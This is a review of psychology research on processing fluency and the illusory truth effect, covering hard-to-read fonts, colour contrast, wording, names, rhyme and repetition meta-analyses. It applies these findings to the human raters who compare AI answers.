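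Whether the effect depends on how hard the text is to read is still largely an open question. An experiment that Xie and colleagues discuss found that learning was best at an intermediate level of difficulty, but few of the other studies varied the level. Most researchers may have chosen fonts that were too easy or too hard. If so, a designer would still have to find the best level by trial and error for each text and each kind of reader.

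The idea also led to a typeface, Sans Forgetica, whose letters slant backwards and have gaps. In *Disfluent difficulties are not desirable difficulties*, Taylor and colleagues (2020) confirmed that people found it harder to read than Arial, then ran three memory experiments. According to Learning and the Brain, a blog for teachers, these covered word pairs, facts and the understanding of concepts. Sans Forgetica did not help in any of them, and in some tests people remembered less with it.

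### Friction as a remedy for rater error

People still recommend hard-to-read text, now for AI tools too, although the evidence no longer supports it. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, quotes a new *Harvard Business Review* article on introducing AI tools at work. The article suggests that a transcription tool might display words in a harder-to-read font, because the friction helps people find and correct errors. By Collins's count, other papers had cited *Overcoming Intuition* 1,442 times by November 2025, more than 1,000 of them since Meyer and colleagues published. The two main sets of replications had 349 and 139 citations.

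A company that gave its raters hard-to-read text should expect slower work of the same quality. If ratings took 6% longer, as the maths problems did, a fixed budget would buy about 6% fewer of them. The theory also implies that the difficulty should stop working as a warning once raters know that the font is causing it, as they would after a morning of reading grey italics.

The failure to replicate concerns a proposed remedy and doesn't test the fluency explanation of rater error. That explanation holds that easy text seems truer or better than it is, while the font experiments tested whether difficulty makes people check their answers. Someone doing the bat-and-ball problem isn't judging whether a text is true, and the tempting answer of 10 cents comes from their own head. So these experiments don't show whether a smooth paragraph about the Earth's orbit misleads raters. To find out, researchers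 have to ask people whether statements are true while varying how easy they are to read, for instance through colour contrast.

Thompson and colleagues' results help to explain why hard-to-read text fails to improve thinking. The researchers distinguish how easy a problem is to read from how easily an answer comes to mind. The faster an answer came, the more right it felt and the less time people spent reconsidering it, whatever the font. Alter and colleagues dispute the distinction, arguing that ease of reading is part of ease of answering. But if Thompson and colleagues are right, a rater who already believes the orbit story will recognise it instantly in any font, feel sure of it and spend little time reconsidering it.

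The failure to replicate doesn't weaken the general case for careful raters. Irving and Askell hoped for some slow deliberation from the people who train AI systems, but they didn't propose using hard-to-read text to get it. A hard-to-read font adds about three seconds and gives raters nothing to do with the extra time. Asking raters to look up a claim or compare an answer with a trusted source also slows them down, but it gives them a chance to discover that they're wrong. The font studies aren't evidence about whether that works.

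In Meyer and colleagues' experiments, the 2,145 people who eventually solved all three problems gained about half a problem each, on average, from hints that the tempting answers were wrong. The hard-to-read font had not improved their scores. Similar warnings might help raters, but someone has to know the right answers to write them, and companies often hire raters because nobody has checked the answers yet. Some raters will also need expertise, since about 60% of the people who got the hints still didn't solve all three problems.

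Putting both answers into the same plain style could still help, because it removes a difference in how easy they are to read, whereas the grey font makes everything harder to read.

Anyone who tests friction, such as a hard-to-read font, on real raters could easily mistake a failure for a success, partly because some raters may quit. Meyer and colleagues point out that when people can look at a questionnaire and walk away, an unpleasant font may drive off the least motivated. The average score then rises even though nobody is thinking harder. A company might want its careless raters to leave, but it could find cheaper ways to identify them.

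Annoyed raters may also start guessing, which can make a bias look smaller. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer a polished wrong answer to a clumsy right one, and that a tiresome new interface makes one in five guess at random. The share choosing the wrong answer falls to 66%, which looks like an improvement. But on an easier pair, the same guessing lowers the share choosing the right answer from 90% to 82%. A fair test therefore has to include pairs that raters normally get right, as well as pairs designed to fool them.

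## Experiments on whether easy-to-process statements seem truer

People sometimes rate a statement as slightly truer when it is easier to process, but several careful experiments have failed to find this effect. Experiments on this effect are closer than the hard-font studies to the task of the rater choosing between two explanations of winter.

In most of these experiments, researchers collect trivia that hardly anyone knows, such as whether the Roe River flows into the Missouri, and prepare two versions of each statement, one easy to process and one hard. Half the participants read the easy version of a given statement and half read the hard one. Each participant reads the statement only once and rates how likely it is to be true. Both versions make the same claim, so a difference in the average ratings should come from the way the statement looks or reads.

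Ease of processing is most likely to affect judgments about obscure trivia, because people who know the answer don't need to rely on ease as a cue. The results therefore apply best to raters who don't know enough about the subject to judge an answer.

### Colour contrast

In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported that people were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour stood out from the background than when it nearly faded into it. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency*, put the effect at d = 0.13, below the 0.2 that psychologists usually call small.

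Later results varied widely. Silva and colleagues list a 2006 study in which Parks and Toth varied how easy the lettering was to read and found no significant overall effect. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) varied colour contrast and found d = 0.51. Unkelbach (2007) found effects between 1.09 and 1.65.

Unkelbach's figures are the largest but the least relevant to whether untrained readers trust clear print, because his experiment trained people to link colour with truth. Participants judged whether easy statements were true, such as the claim that Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher, and learned after each one whether they were right. When all the true statements in training were faint and all the false ones were vivid, people later judged new faint statements truer.

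Hansen and colleagues explain their larger effect by proposing that readers get used to whatever they are reading and notice ease mainly when it changes. A clear statement that follows several faint ones would then feel unexpectedly easy, and readers would take that feeling as a sign of truth. If this is right, polish should matter more when a rater sees a smooth answer next to a clumsy one than when the rater scores answers one at a time.

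Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tested this account in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They varied how many statements in a row appeared at the same contrast before it switched, and in one condition participants calibrated the colours first. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did affect ease of reading. But people rated those statements no truer, whether or not the clear print came as a surprise.

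Aktepe and Heck then combined their two experiments with the published ones in a meta-analysis. They concluded that the effect of contrast on truth judgments may be less robust than researchers had thought. If anything, publication bias probably inflated their estimate of the effect.

### Concrete words and simple sentences

AI companies generally show raters every answer in the same clear print, so wording is a closer match to polish than colour is.

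In 2010 Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that people believe concrete sentences more than abstract ones. For example, their participants thought it more likely that Dickens "wrote" the play *Miss Sara Sampson* than that the play "is by" Dickens. (Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote it.) They proposed that a verb like "wrote" calls up a vivid picture of someone acting, which makes the claim feel easy to verify.

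The effect among the 46 participants was 0.48, measured within each person (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.78). Other researchers later used the finding in work on political persuasion and eyewitness testimony.

Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with about five times as many people. The study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before they collected any data. They translated the original 52 statements from German and had Hansen check the translations.

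| | Original | Replication on paper | Replication online |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 46 | 246 | 220 |
| Average truth rating, concrete (1 to 6) | – | 3.57 | 3.66 |
| Average truth rating, abstract (1 to 6) | – | 3.54 | 3.63 |
| Effect size, within person | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.19 to 0.78 | −0.03 to 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.22 |

Neither replication found a significant effect. Henderson and colleagues had set 0.228 in advance as the smallest effect they would count, and both confidence intervals end just below it. They chose that threshold because it was the smallest effect their planned sample could reliably detect, not because smaller effects would be unimportant. So a very small effect may still exist. Pooling the two experiments gives an effect of about 0.09, which is borderline significant. Even if real, this effect would be only about 0.03 points on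 a six-point scale.

Hansen had suggested that the replication might fail because some statements concerned places close to the original Swiss participants but far from British and American ones. Henderson and colleagues therefore wrote local versions, for instance replacing a claim about the number of bridges in Hamburg with one about the number of surveillance cameras in London. The local versions didn't produce a significant effect either.

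There is also little evidence that simpler sentence structure makes statements seem truer. In *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, Schmidt and Heck (2024) ran three online experiments using a simple and a complex version of each trivia statement. In the first two, people took longer over the complex sentences but believed them just as much. The same people believed repeated statements more than new ones, so they weren't ignoring the task.

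Fluency theory can explain such a result after the fact by assuming that readers noticed the awkward wording, blamed it for their difficulty and discounted that difficulty. In a doctoral thesis, *The Repetition-Based Truth Effect* (Schmidt, 2025), Oliver Schmidt acknowledges that the null results fit the theory only with this extra assumption, which makes the theory hard to prove wrong because it can then fit the results whether or not ease raises belief.

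Schmidt and Heck's third experiment tested whether readers discount difficulty once they notice its source. It used improved statements of equal length and made the complexity more noticeable to some participants than to others. If readers do discount difficulty, simple wording should have had a weaker effect on the participants who were more likely to notice the complexity. Simple sentences did seem truer this time, but only slightly, and how noticeable the complexity was made no difference. So wording may have a real effect on belief, but discounting doesn't seem to explain why the effect was missing before.

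### Names that are hard to pronounce

Researchers have also varied how easy a name is to pronounce while keeping the rest of the statement the same. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If it's difficult to pronounce, it must be risky*, asked people to judge how harmful food additives were from their names alone. People thought additives with names like Hnegripitrom were more harmful than those with names like Magnalroxate. Song and Schwarz traced this to novelty, since hard names seemed less familiar and unfamiliar substances seemed more dangerous. Similarly, they found that a hard name made an amusement-park ride seem more likely to make people sick, but also more exciting.

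Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014) tested judgments of truth rather than risk in *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*. They told 105 psychology students that international students had sent in their favourite trivia, and that some of it was wrong. Each claim, such as that turtles are deaf, appeared on the screen after a name that was either easy to pronounce, such as Andrian Babeshko, or hard, such as Yevgeny Dherzhinsky. The students judged 55% of the claims true when the name was easy and 50% when it was hard. For false claims alone, the figures were 49% and 45%.

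Each student judged eight claims with easy names and eight with hard ones, so the easy names led to less than one extra "true" judgment for every two students.

Newman and colleagues suggest that easy names made people more trusting, not just that hard names made them suspicious. Their evidence is weak because they compare the 55% with a baseline of 52%, which is the share of people who answered the claims correctly in an earlier test, not the share who called them true.

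The strongest recent evidence on names concerns liking and trust. In *Mood and fluency*, Löffler, Naber and colleagues (2024) ran six experiments with 1,183 people. Participants said how much they liked strings of letters, or how much they would trust eBay sellers with those names. They consistently liked and trusted the easy-to-process strings more, whatever mood the researchers had put them in, and even when they had more relevant information about the sellers.

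Telling people about the bias didn't remove it. Löffler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told participants that some sellers' names were easier to pronounce than others and asked them to disregard this. These participants were as affected as those who had not been told. Löffler and colleagues found the same resistance to correction in their own work. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that people stop relying on ease once they know it comes from something irrelevant.

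### Ten names are a small sample

Štěpán Bahník and Marek Vranka repeated the food-additive study with the original names and got the original result. Then they made up new names, and the result mostly disappeared.

In one experiment, 572 people rated the harmfulness of substances from a list of 60 names, 10 from the original study and 50 new. Among the original names, those that were easier to pronounce seemed clearly less harmful. Among the new names, the effect was about a quarter as large and not significant. In another experiment, 186 Czech participants rated original and new names in the food-additive scenario. The effect again appeared for the original names and was close to zero for the new ones.

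The second experiment also raises a problem for Song and Schwarz's explanation. Hard names seemed more novel whether they were original or new, but the new ones didn't seem significantly more harmful. If novelty made a substance seem harmful, the hard new names should have seemed more harmful too.

The original names most likely differed in ways unrelated to pronunciation. For example, Magnalroxate might remind people of milk of magnesia. Every name has quirks like this, and with only a few names, the quirks may not cancel out.

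Suppose each name's quirks shift its harmfulness rating up or down by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and a study uses m easy names and m hard ones. Even if pronunciation has no effect, the two groups' average ratings will differ by a random amount with standard deviation σ√(2/m). If σ is half a point on the rating scale, that is 0.32 points with five names of each kind and 0.14 with 25.

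The formula doesn't include the number of participants. Testing ten thousand people on the same ten names gives a very precise estimate of how those names differ, but it is no better evidence about other names than a small study. It can also make a chance difference look highly significant. The usual statistical tests treat the participants as a sample from a larger population, but the names as the only names in existence. To generalise to other names, researchers need to use many names and analyse them as a sample too.

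A direct replication won't reveal that a result depends on the particular materials used, because it uses the same ones. Bahník and Vranka asked people to imagine travelling through a war zone and to judge how dangerous cities were from their names. In one study, cities with easier names seemed more dangerous, as the researchers had predicted. When they changed a few of the names and ran the study again, cities with easier names seemed safer.

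The colour experiments mostly avoid this problem because researchers can show every statement in both strong and weak contrast, which cancels out any quirks in the statement. Newman and colleagues could do this only in part, because a name like Hnegripitrom can't be made easy to pronounce. They paired each claim with easy and hard names equally often and matched the names by region, but their result still depends on eight easy names and eight hard ones.

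The same limit applies to experiments on AI answers. If 2,000 people compare a polished wrong answer with a clumsy right one on ten questions, the sample of questions is still small. The orbit story may be unusually convincing, and most polished wrong answers might fool far fewer people.

### Rhyme as reason

The finding that people judge sayings to be more accurate when they rhyme comes from McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*. Participants rated the accuracy of unfamiliar sayings about human behaviour. Some read a rhyming original, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", while others read a version with the same meaning but no rhyme, which replaced "reveals" with "unmasks".

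Rhyming sayings are one of the better parallels to polished prose, because the rhyme improves the wording without adding any evidence. But rewording a saying to remove the rhyme can change other things too. "Unmasks" is a slightly odd word for what alcohol does to a secret, so some people may have marked the non-rhyming version down because it was badly worded. Researchers can reduce this problem by using many sayings and checking that the altered versions sound equally natural.

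The rhyme effect shrank, as fluency theory predicts, when McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. The opposite happened with the eBay sellers. One possible reason is that people can still judge a saying by its content, whereas people who ignore how a seller's name sounds have little else to judge by. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since names still influenced people who had better information about the seller.

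It would cost a company almost nothing to tell raters to judge an answer's content and not how well it is written. The rhyme study gives some reason to hope this would help, but it is only one study, from 2000. Unless a large direct replication supports the rhyme effect, it seems reasonable to give it roughly even odds of holding up, as with other famous findings about judgment.

### Beauty and truth

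Fluency theorists have often treated ease of processing as a single feeling that affects many judgments. In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (2018), Schwarz argues that judgments of beauty and truth both draw on this feeling, which is why people find it plausible that a beautiful idea is likely to be true. On this view, the source of the ease shouldn't matter much.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, tested this by varying how familiar a statement's content was and how easy it was to read. Participants first read 28 trivia statements. Later they saw 56, half of which restated the earlier ones in different words. Some of the 56 were shown in strong contrast and others in very weak contrast. In the first experiment, with 264 people, one group rated how true each statement was and the other rated how pretty it looked.

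People rating prettiness may have stopped reading the statements. In the second experiment, 102 people therefore saw each statement for five seconds and learned which rating to give only after it disappeared.

| Change to the statement | Rating (1 to 6) | Rise in first experiment | Rise in second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong contrast instead of weak | Truth | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Strong contrast instead of weak | Prettiness | 1.00 | 1.28 |
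| Familiar content instead of new | Truth | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Familiar content instead of new | Prettiness | not significant | 0.16 |

Unlike Aktepe and Heck, Vogel and colleagues found a significant effect of contrast on truth ratings in both experiments. Converted to within-person effect sizes, these are about 0.25 and 0.40. But Vogel and colleagues used extremely faint text, with a contrast ratio below 1.5, while web accessibility guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 for ordinary text. Even text this faint changed truth ratings by at most a quarter of a point.

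Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can tell different kinds of ease apart and use the kind that seems relevant, such as ease of seeing when they judge how something looks and ease of understanding when they judge whether it is true. They add that contrast might matter more when it is the only cue, because their participants could always use familiarity too. That is possible, but Reber and Schwarz varied contrast alone and still found an effect of only 0.13.

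An anonymous reviewer, whose comments accompany *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026), objects to this kind of conclusion. The reviewer accepts that contrast affects belief less than repetition does, but suggests that the contrast in these studies may have made statements feel less easy to process than repetition did. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to adjust them until the statements felt equally easy.

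This is a good objection to any general claim that ease of understanding is the more powerful kind of ease, but it doesn't explain all the results in the table. If contrast produced less ease than familiar content did, it should also have had a smaller effect on prettiness, but its effect was far larger.

A defender of the single-feeling view could reply that the prettiness ratings have little to do with ease. Vogel and colleagues put text on randomly coloured backgrounds, and people may just dislike how pale lettering looks when it blends into the background. If so, the experiments show less about kinds of ease than they seem to, but they still show that making text much harder to see barely changes whether people believe it.

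Learning experiments offer separate evidence that people can distinguish between sources of ease, though apparently only when they can compare them. Unkelbach taught people that faint, low-contrast statements were true, then tested them with repeated and new statements. They trusted the new ones more, as though they had learned a general rule that easy-to-process statements are false. But when Silva and colleagues varied contrast and repetition together in the test, people applied what they had learned only to contrast and went on believing repeated statements.

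A statement can also be easier to process but less believed. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom (2017) in which people first read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera. They then responded faster to the true statement that *Falstaff* was his last opera, but believed it less. Unkelbach and Rom argue that people judge a statement's truth by whether it agrees with what is in their memory, not by how easy it is to process. Vogel and colleagues reply that response times reflect both ease of seeing and ease of understanding, and that fitting a statement to existing knowledge is part of understanding it. This reply defends the fluency theory but makes the two explanations very similar. If ease of understanding includes agreement with what a person already believes, then a rater who prefers the orbit story because they already believe it is also showing a fluency effect,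 and the theory no longer separates the effect of polish from that of prior belief.

In their account of why chat models repeat themselves, Zhang and colleagues cite fluency research for the claim that people see easy-to-process content as both truer and better. The experiments support "better" more strongly than "truer", at least when the ease comes from appearance or names. A rater may give a good deal of credit for a clean layout when asked which answer is better, but would probably give less when asked which is correct. A company that wants to know about correctness should therefore ask about it separately.

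## Meta-analyses of repetition and belief

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have come across it before. Psychologists call this the truth effect, or the illusory truth effect. It has the best support of all the findings that alignment authors borrow. Well over a hundred studies have found it, some large and preregistered. It also seems much larger than the effect of simpler or more concrete wording.

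### One statement, shown twice

Lynn Hasher and two colleagues published the first experiment on repetition and belief in 1977. One of their statements was that lithium is the lightest of all metals. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, people judged the validity of a set of statements, then judged further sets two and four weeks later. The later sets mixed repeated statements with new ones, and people rated the repeated ones as more valid, whether they were true or false.

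Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read the lithium statement among several dozen others while doing a task unrelated to truth, such as sorting the statements by topic or rating how interesting they are. In the test phase, a few minutes to several weeks later, they rate how true each statement is. Usually half of the statements in this phase are repeats and half are new. The truth effect is the difference between the average ratings of the two halves.

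For other participants, the lithium statement is one of the new ones, so the difference can't arise just because that statement sounds plausible.

### The size of the average effect

The largest meta-analysis is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, by Steeven Ye and colleagues. It combines 366 effects from 182 studies, with 31,184 participants. The average effect before correction is g = 0.57, according to its *Supplementary Information*. But the smaller studies reported larger effects, a typical sign of publication bias, so Ye and colleagues also calculated a corrected average.

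Their correction fits the line g = b₀ + b₁ × SE² to all the effects, where SE is each effect's standard error. Larger studies have smaller standard errors, so the intercept b₀, where SE is zero, estimates what an infinitely large study would find. That estimate is g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.44.

The previous meta-analysis, by Dechêne and colleagues in 2010, covered 51 studies and put the effect at 0.50 when comparing repeated statements with new ones. Before correction, the newer average is slightly higher than the old one, and the correction lowers it to 0.37.

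Some researchers doubt that it is possible to average the results in this literature. In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) report that they dropped a planned meta-analysis because so many papers left out the necessary numbers. About half of the studies they found gave neither a measure of how widely ratings varied nor enough information to calculate one.

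Ye and colleagues filled such gaps with values from other studies, estimating the standard deviation for 136 effects and the correlation between ratings of repeated and new statements for 282. When they used the lowest and highest plausible values instead of the middle ones, the result ranged only from 0.35 to 0.44, so the average is fairly secure. Its confidence interval may be too narrow, though. The statistical reviewer points out in the *Peer Review File* that guessed correlations can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

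The truth effect also varies a lot between experimental conditions. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 in the underlying effect. If the underlying effects follow a bell curve, about one condition in five produces no truth effect or a reversed one. In some of these conditions, researchers told people that the statements were false.

*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) combines 808,231 individual trials from 59 studies with shared raw data. When people had to answer "true" or "false", repeating a statement multiplied the odds of "true" by 1.87. For a typical person and a typical statement, the paper's model implies that repetition raises the chance of answering "true" from about 51% to 66%.

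### Mixed lists

Nearly all these experiments mix repeated and new statements in the test phase, which may make the effect look larger than it would be in other settings. Two reviewers of the 2026 meta-analysis objected that the first draft combined such studies with ones in which each person sees only repeated statements or only new ones. They pointed to earlier work, including a 2009 paper by Dechêne and colleagues, that found a larger effect with mixed lists. A third reviewer wanted the meta-analysis to address the same question because it bears on the theory. If people judge a statement by whether it feels easier than the others in the list, they can't do so when all the statements are equally familiar.

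Ye and colleagues responded by comparing the two designs. The effect was 0.38 with mixed lists and 0.17 with separate groups, and the difference was not significant. But they had 361 effects from mixed lists and only five from separate groups, and the confidence interval for the separate groups runs from −0.28 to 0.61. That is too little data to settle the dispute, and the earlier experiments that compared the designs directly are better evidence. Until there are more of those experiments, 0.37 is best read as the effect of repetition on people who see familiar and unfamiliar claims together.

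### Preregistration, replication and time

Much of this literature is weak by the usual standards for credible research. Henderson, Westwood and Simons found 93 papers reporting 181 studies. Only 15 of the papers included a preregistered study, and only three repeated a study from a different paper. Three-quarters of the studies used trivia, more than half used students, and all the published ones came from Western countries.

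Of the 129 studies that reported an overall test of the truth effect, 96% found it. That rate is high, but statistical power could explain much of it. A study with 89 people, the average for laboratory studies, would detect a true effect of 0.37 about 94% of the time if people's ratings of repeated and new statements correlate at 0.5. However, some studies had as few as 12 participants, and the true effect varies, so some failures have probably gone unreported.

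*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), a registered report, provides better evidence. The researchers recruited 608 people in Britain, who first sorted trivia statements by topic and then rated how true repeated and new statements were immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. Repeated statements averaged 4.52 out of 7 and new ones 4.14. The effect appeared at all four delays and shrank as the delay grew.

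Neither meta-analysis had found that the effect declined steadily as the delay grew. In the 2010 one, the effect was 0.48 within a day, 0.43 within a week and 0.48 after longer delays. Those figures come from different experiments, which also differed in their statements, tasks and participants, and these differences could easily mask a decline. The registered report varied only the delay, so it is better evidence of whether the effect declines over time.

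### Differences between people and statements

Unlike the effect of hard names, which nearly vanished when researchers invented new names, the effect of repetition holds across different statements. In the true-or-false data, Lesche and Stump estimate an average effect of 0.63 on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 across 1,357 statements. Repetition therefore raises belief in nearly all of these statements by a similar amount.

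The effect of repetition varies much more between people, with a standard deviation of 0.67. Repetition multiplies the odds of answering "true" by about 3.7 for someone one standard deviation above the average and has no effect on someone one standard deviation below it.

To identify susceptible raters and train or reassign them, a company would need many judgments from each rater. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) gives the reliability of a person's score as γ²/(γ² + 2/L), where γ is the spread of true effects between people divided by the random noise in a single judgment, and L is the number of statements of each kind. The median γ across its datasets is 0.41. At that value, each rater would have to judge about 36 repeated and 36 new statements to reach a reliability of 0.75.

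There is also no simple profile of who is susceptible to the effect. Studies have tested whether people who enjoy thinking hard, or who dislike uncertainty, are more or less prone to it, and the results conflict. Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect that unreliable scores are part of the reason.

### What shrinks the effect

The table gives some of the averages from Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis after the correction for small studies.

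| Condition | Truth effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first exposure, people only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| At first exposure, people did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| At first exposure, people judged truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Ordinary statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
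| A warning before exposure that some statements might be false | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 163 |
| No such warning | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 41 |
| A sign at exposure that the particular statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |

Asking people to judge truth the first time they see a statement removes most of the effect of repetition on belief. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) show this in two experiments with the same materials, reported in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. Participants saw 60 claims about invented products, each labelled as advertising, as a scientific finding, or not at all. In the first experiment, 527 people just read the claims, and later rated them truer than new claims. In the second, 519 people rated the truth of each claim as they first read it, and later rated repeated and new claims about the same.

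When people judge truth at first exposure, hardly anyone seems to remain susceptible to repetition. The average effect is near zero, and Zajdler and Schnuerch found that the differences between people almost disappear too, with a typical standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.25 after other tasks. The near-zero average therefore doesn't seem to result from repetition making some people more trusting and others more suspicious.

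Bell and colleagues think that people who judge a claim store a mental note, "true" or "false", and sometimes retrieve it later instead of relying on familiarity. In line with this, claims marked as advertising got slightly lower ratings in the later test, but only from people who had judged truth at the start. Such notes fade, and in an earlier experiment by Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder, the truth effect was absent after ten minutes but had returned a week later.

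If the explanation is right, judging a claim's truth on first reading protects people from the effect of repetition but not from an error in that first judgment. Someone who wrongly decides that the Earth's orbit causes winter would remember the claim as true and might trust it more the next time they read it.

General warnings do much less. The meta-analysis found no reliable benefit from telling people that some statements might be false, either before they first read them or before the final test. This result is weaker than it looks, because nearly half of the effects came from studies that didn't make clear what participants had been told at the start. In a direct test by Madeline Jalbert and colleagues (2020), a warning before the first reading reduced the effect, but a warning just before the test did not. The reviewers suggest this is because people who have to rate the truth of a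 statement already know it could be false, so they learn nothing new from a warning at that point.

Telling people that a particular statement is false can reverse the repetition effect, so that they believe the statement less than a new one. The method of correction seemed to matter. In the *Supplementary Information*, the effect was −0.90 when corrections came after the whole exposure phase and 0.27 with a simple "false" label. These figures rest on seven and five effect sizes, respectively, so they could change a lot with more data.

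The wording of the claim may also matter. Ye and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which repetition did not reliably raise belief in headlines phrased as questions. That would make sense, since a question doesn't assert anything for the reader to accept. But a single study on headlines is weak evidence for rewriting rating tasks.

### Does knowledge protect people?

Lisa Fazio and three colleagues (2015) reported that repetition makes people more likely to believe statements that contradict what they know, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. To explain the result, they compared two models of how people decide whether a statement is true. In one, people search their memory first and rely on how easy the statement is to process only if they find nothing. In the other, people rely on ease first and consult their knowledge only if ease doesn't give them an answer.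 The second model fitted their data better.

A reassessment in December 2025 came to the opposite conclusion. The two models did about equally well in a reanalysis of existing data, but two new experiments with 324 people, under conditions designed to tell the models apart, strongly favoured the model in which knowledge comes first.

Other evidence also suggests that knowledge reduces the effect of repetition on belief. Repetition does not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements. In Zajdler and Schnuerch's data, people differ in their response to repetition when the trivia is obscure, but hardly at all when most people know the answer. Datasets with small differences between people generally also had small average effects, so repetition probably had little effect on belief when the answer was well known. The datasets also differed in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

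Knowledge-first models still allow for mistakes, because people don't always retrieve what they know. A correct general view may not prevent mistakes either, as the title of *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* indicates. A person can accept climate science without knowing the answer to a specific sceptical claim.

Even if repetition multiplied everyone's odds of accepting a claim by 1.87, it would rarely overturn a confident judgment. A rater who would otherwise accept the orbit story 10% of the time would accept it about 17% of the time. For a rater with no idea whether it was true, the chance would rise from 50% to about 65%.

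### Three explanations

The usual explanation for why repetition increases belief is processing fluency. People who have already read that lithium is the lightest metal process the sentence more easily the second time, and they take that ease as a sign of truth.

Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom's referential theory puts more weight on what is in memory. On this account, the first reading activates what a person associates with "lithium", "metal" and "light" and links those ideas. At the second reading, people judge the statement true because those ideas fit together. The theory predicts that seeing the same words again isn't enough to increase belief. Someone who has read that lithium is the lightest metal shouldn't become more willing to believe that it is the heaviest.

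The results for paraphrases are consistent with both theories. When the test statement repeated the meaning in different words, the average effect in the meta-analysis was 0.63, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition. The difference was not significant and only 16 effects involved paraphrases, but the truth effect clearly doesn't require exact repetition. This matters for AI answers, which tend to repeat a claim in different words.

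According to the third account, people have learned from experience that ease and truth go together. This explains why they read ease as truth rather than something else, so it can be correct alongside either of the other two accounts. Hassan and Barber (2021) present it this way in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. They showed people trivia up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising with the number of repetitions. The best evidence for learning is that training can reverse the link, as in Unkelbach's experiments with faint and vivid statements.

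People don't relearn the link easily, though. Bell and colleagues varied whether 20% or 60% of the product claims came from advertising, and it made no significant difference to the truth effect. Participants in a similar earlier study had noticed and remembered such proportions, but they didn't seem to use them when judging truth.

A fourth explanation is that people forget where they read a statement and credit it to a more credible source. If so, the truth effect should grow over time as memory of the source fades. Henderson, Simons and Barr found that it shrinks, which counts against forgetting as the main cause, although they did not design their study to compare explanations.

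### When repetition is good evidence

Trusting a familiar claim is often reasonable. Suppose a question has one right answer and four wrong ones, and each source gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. With two independent sources, the chance that both are right is ½ × ½ = 1/4, and the chance that both give the same wrong answer is 4 × (1/8)² = 1/16. If they agree, the odds that their answer is right are therefore 4 to 1, compared with even odds for a single source.

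This works only because the sources are independent. If the second source copied the first, they would always agree, and the odds would still be even.

Ease of processing can be informative in the same way, as two reviewers point out in the *Peer Review File*. It correlates with most of what people sensibly check, including whether other people support a claim. But a copied claim can feel as easy to process as one that independent sources agree on.

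Several answers from the same chat model are closer to copies than to independent sources. If four of them give the orbit explanation for winter, a rater learns a lot about what the model tends to say but very little about whether the explanation is correct.

### Why repetition doesn't settle the case for polish

Repetition makes a claim easier to read, but it also leaves the reader with a memory of the claim, a feeling of having met it before and perhaps stronger links between its ideas. The truth effect therefore doesn't prove that easy reading makes a text seem true. A polished answer that the rater has never seen may be easy to read, but it has none of these other effects, and the experiments on sentence structure and colour contrast suggest that ease alone has little effect on belief.

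The conditions that strengthen the truth effect also suggest that memory plays a part. The effect tends to be larger when people first see each statement for more than five seconds, and Zajdler and Schnuerch describe an experiment in which it grew when people had to relate the statements to themselves. Ye and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't test the theories, and fluency theorists can reply that anything learned more thoroughly is easier to process later. But that kind of ease comes from having already learned a claim, so a smooth paragraph can't provide it on first reading.

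The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' argument about typical text. The truth effect is about familiar claims, and conventional prose can use familiar phrases to make an unfamiliar claim. For example, a new and false statement about lithium isn't a repeated claim just because it uses common words.

### When raters meet repetition

In a simple comparison of two answers, a rater usually reads each one once, so repetition can favour the wrong answer only if the rater has seen its claim elsewhere more often than the right answer's.

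For raters, the truth effect most likely arises outside work. Many will have heard the orbit story long before they saw it in an AI answer, and probably nobody asked them to judge it at the time. By the time they see it in an answer, however, the truth effect is hard to distinguish from an ordinary misconception.

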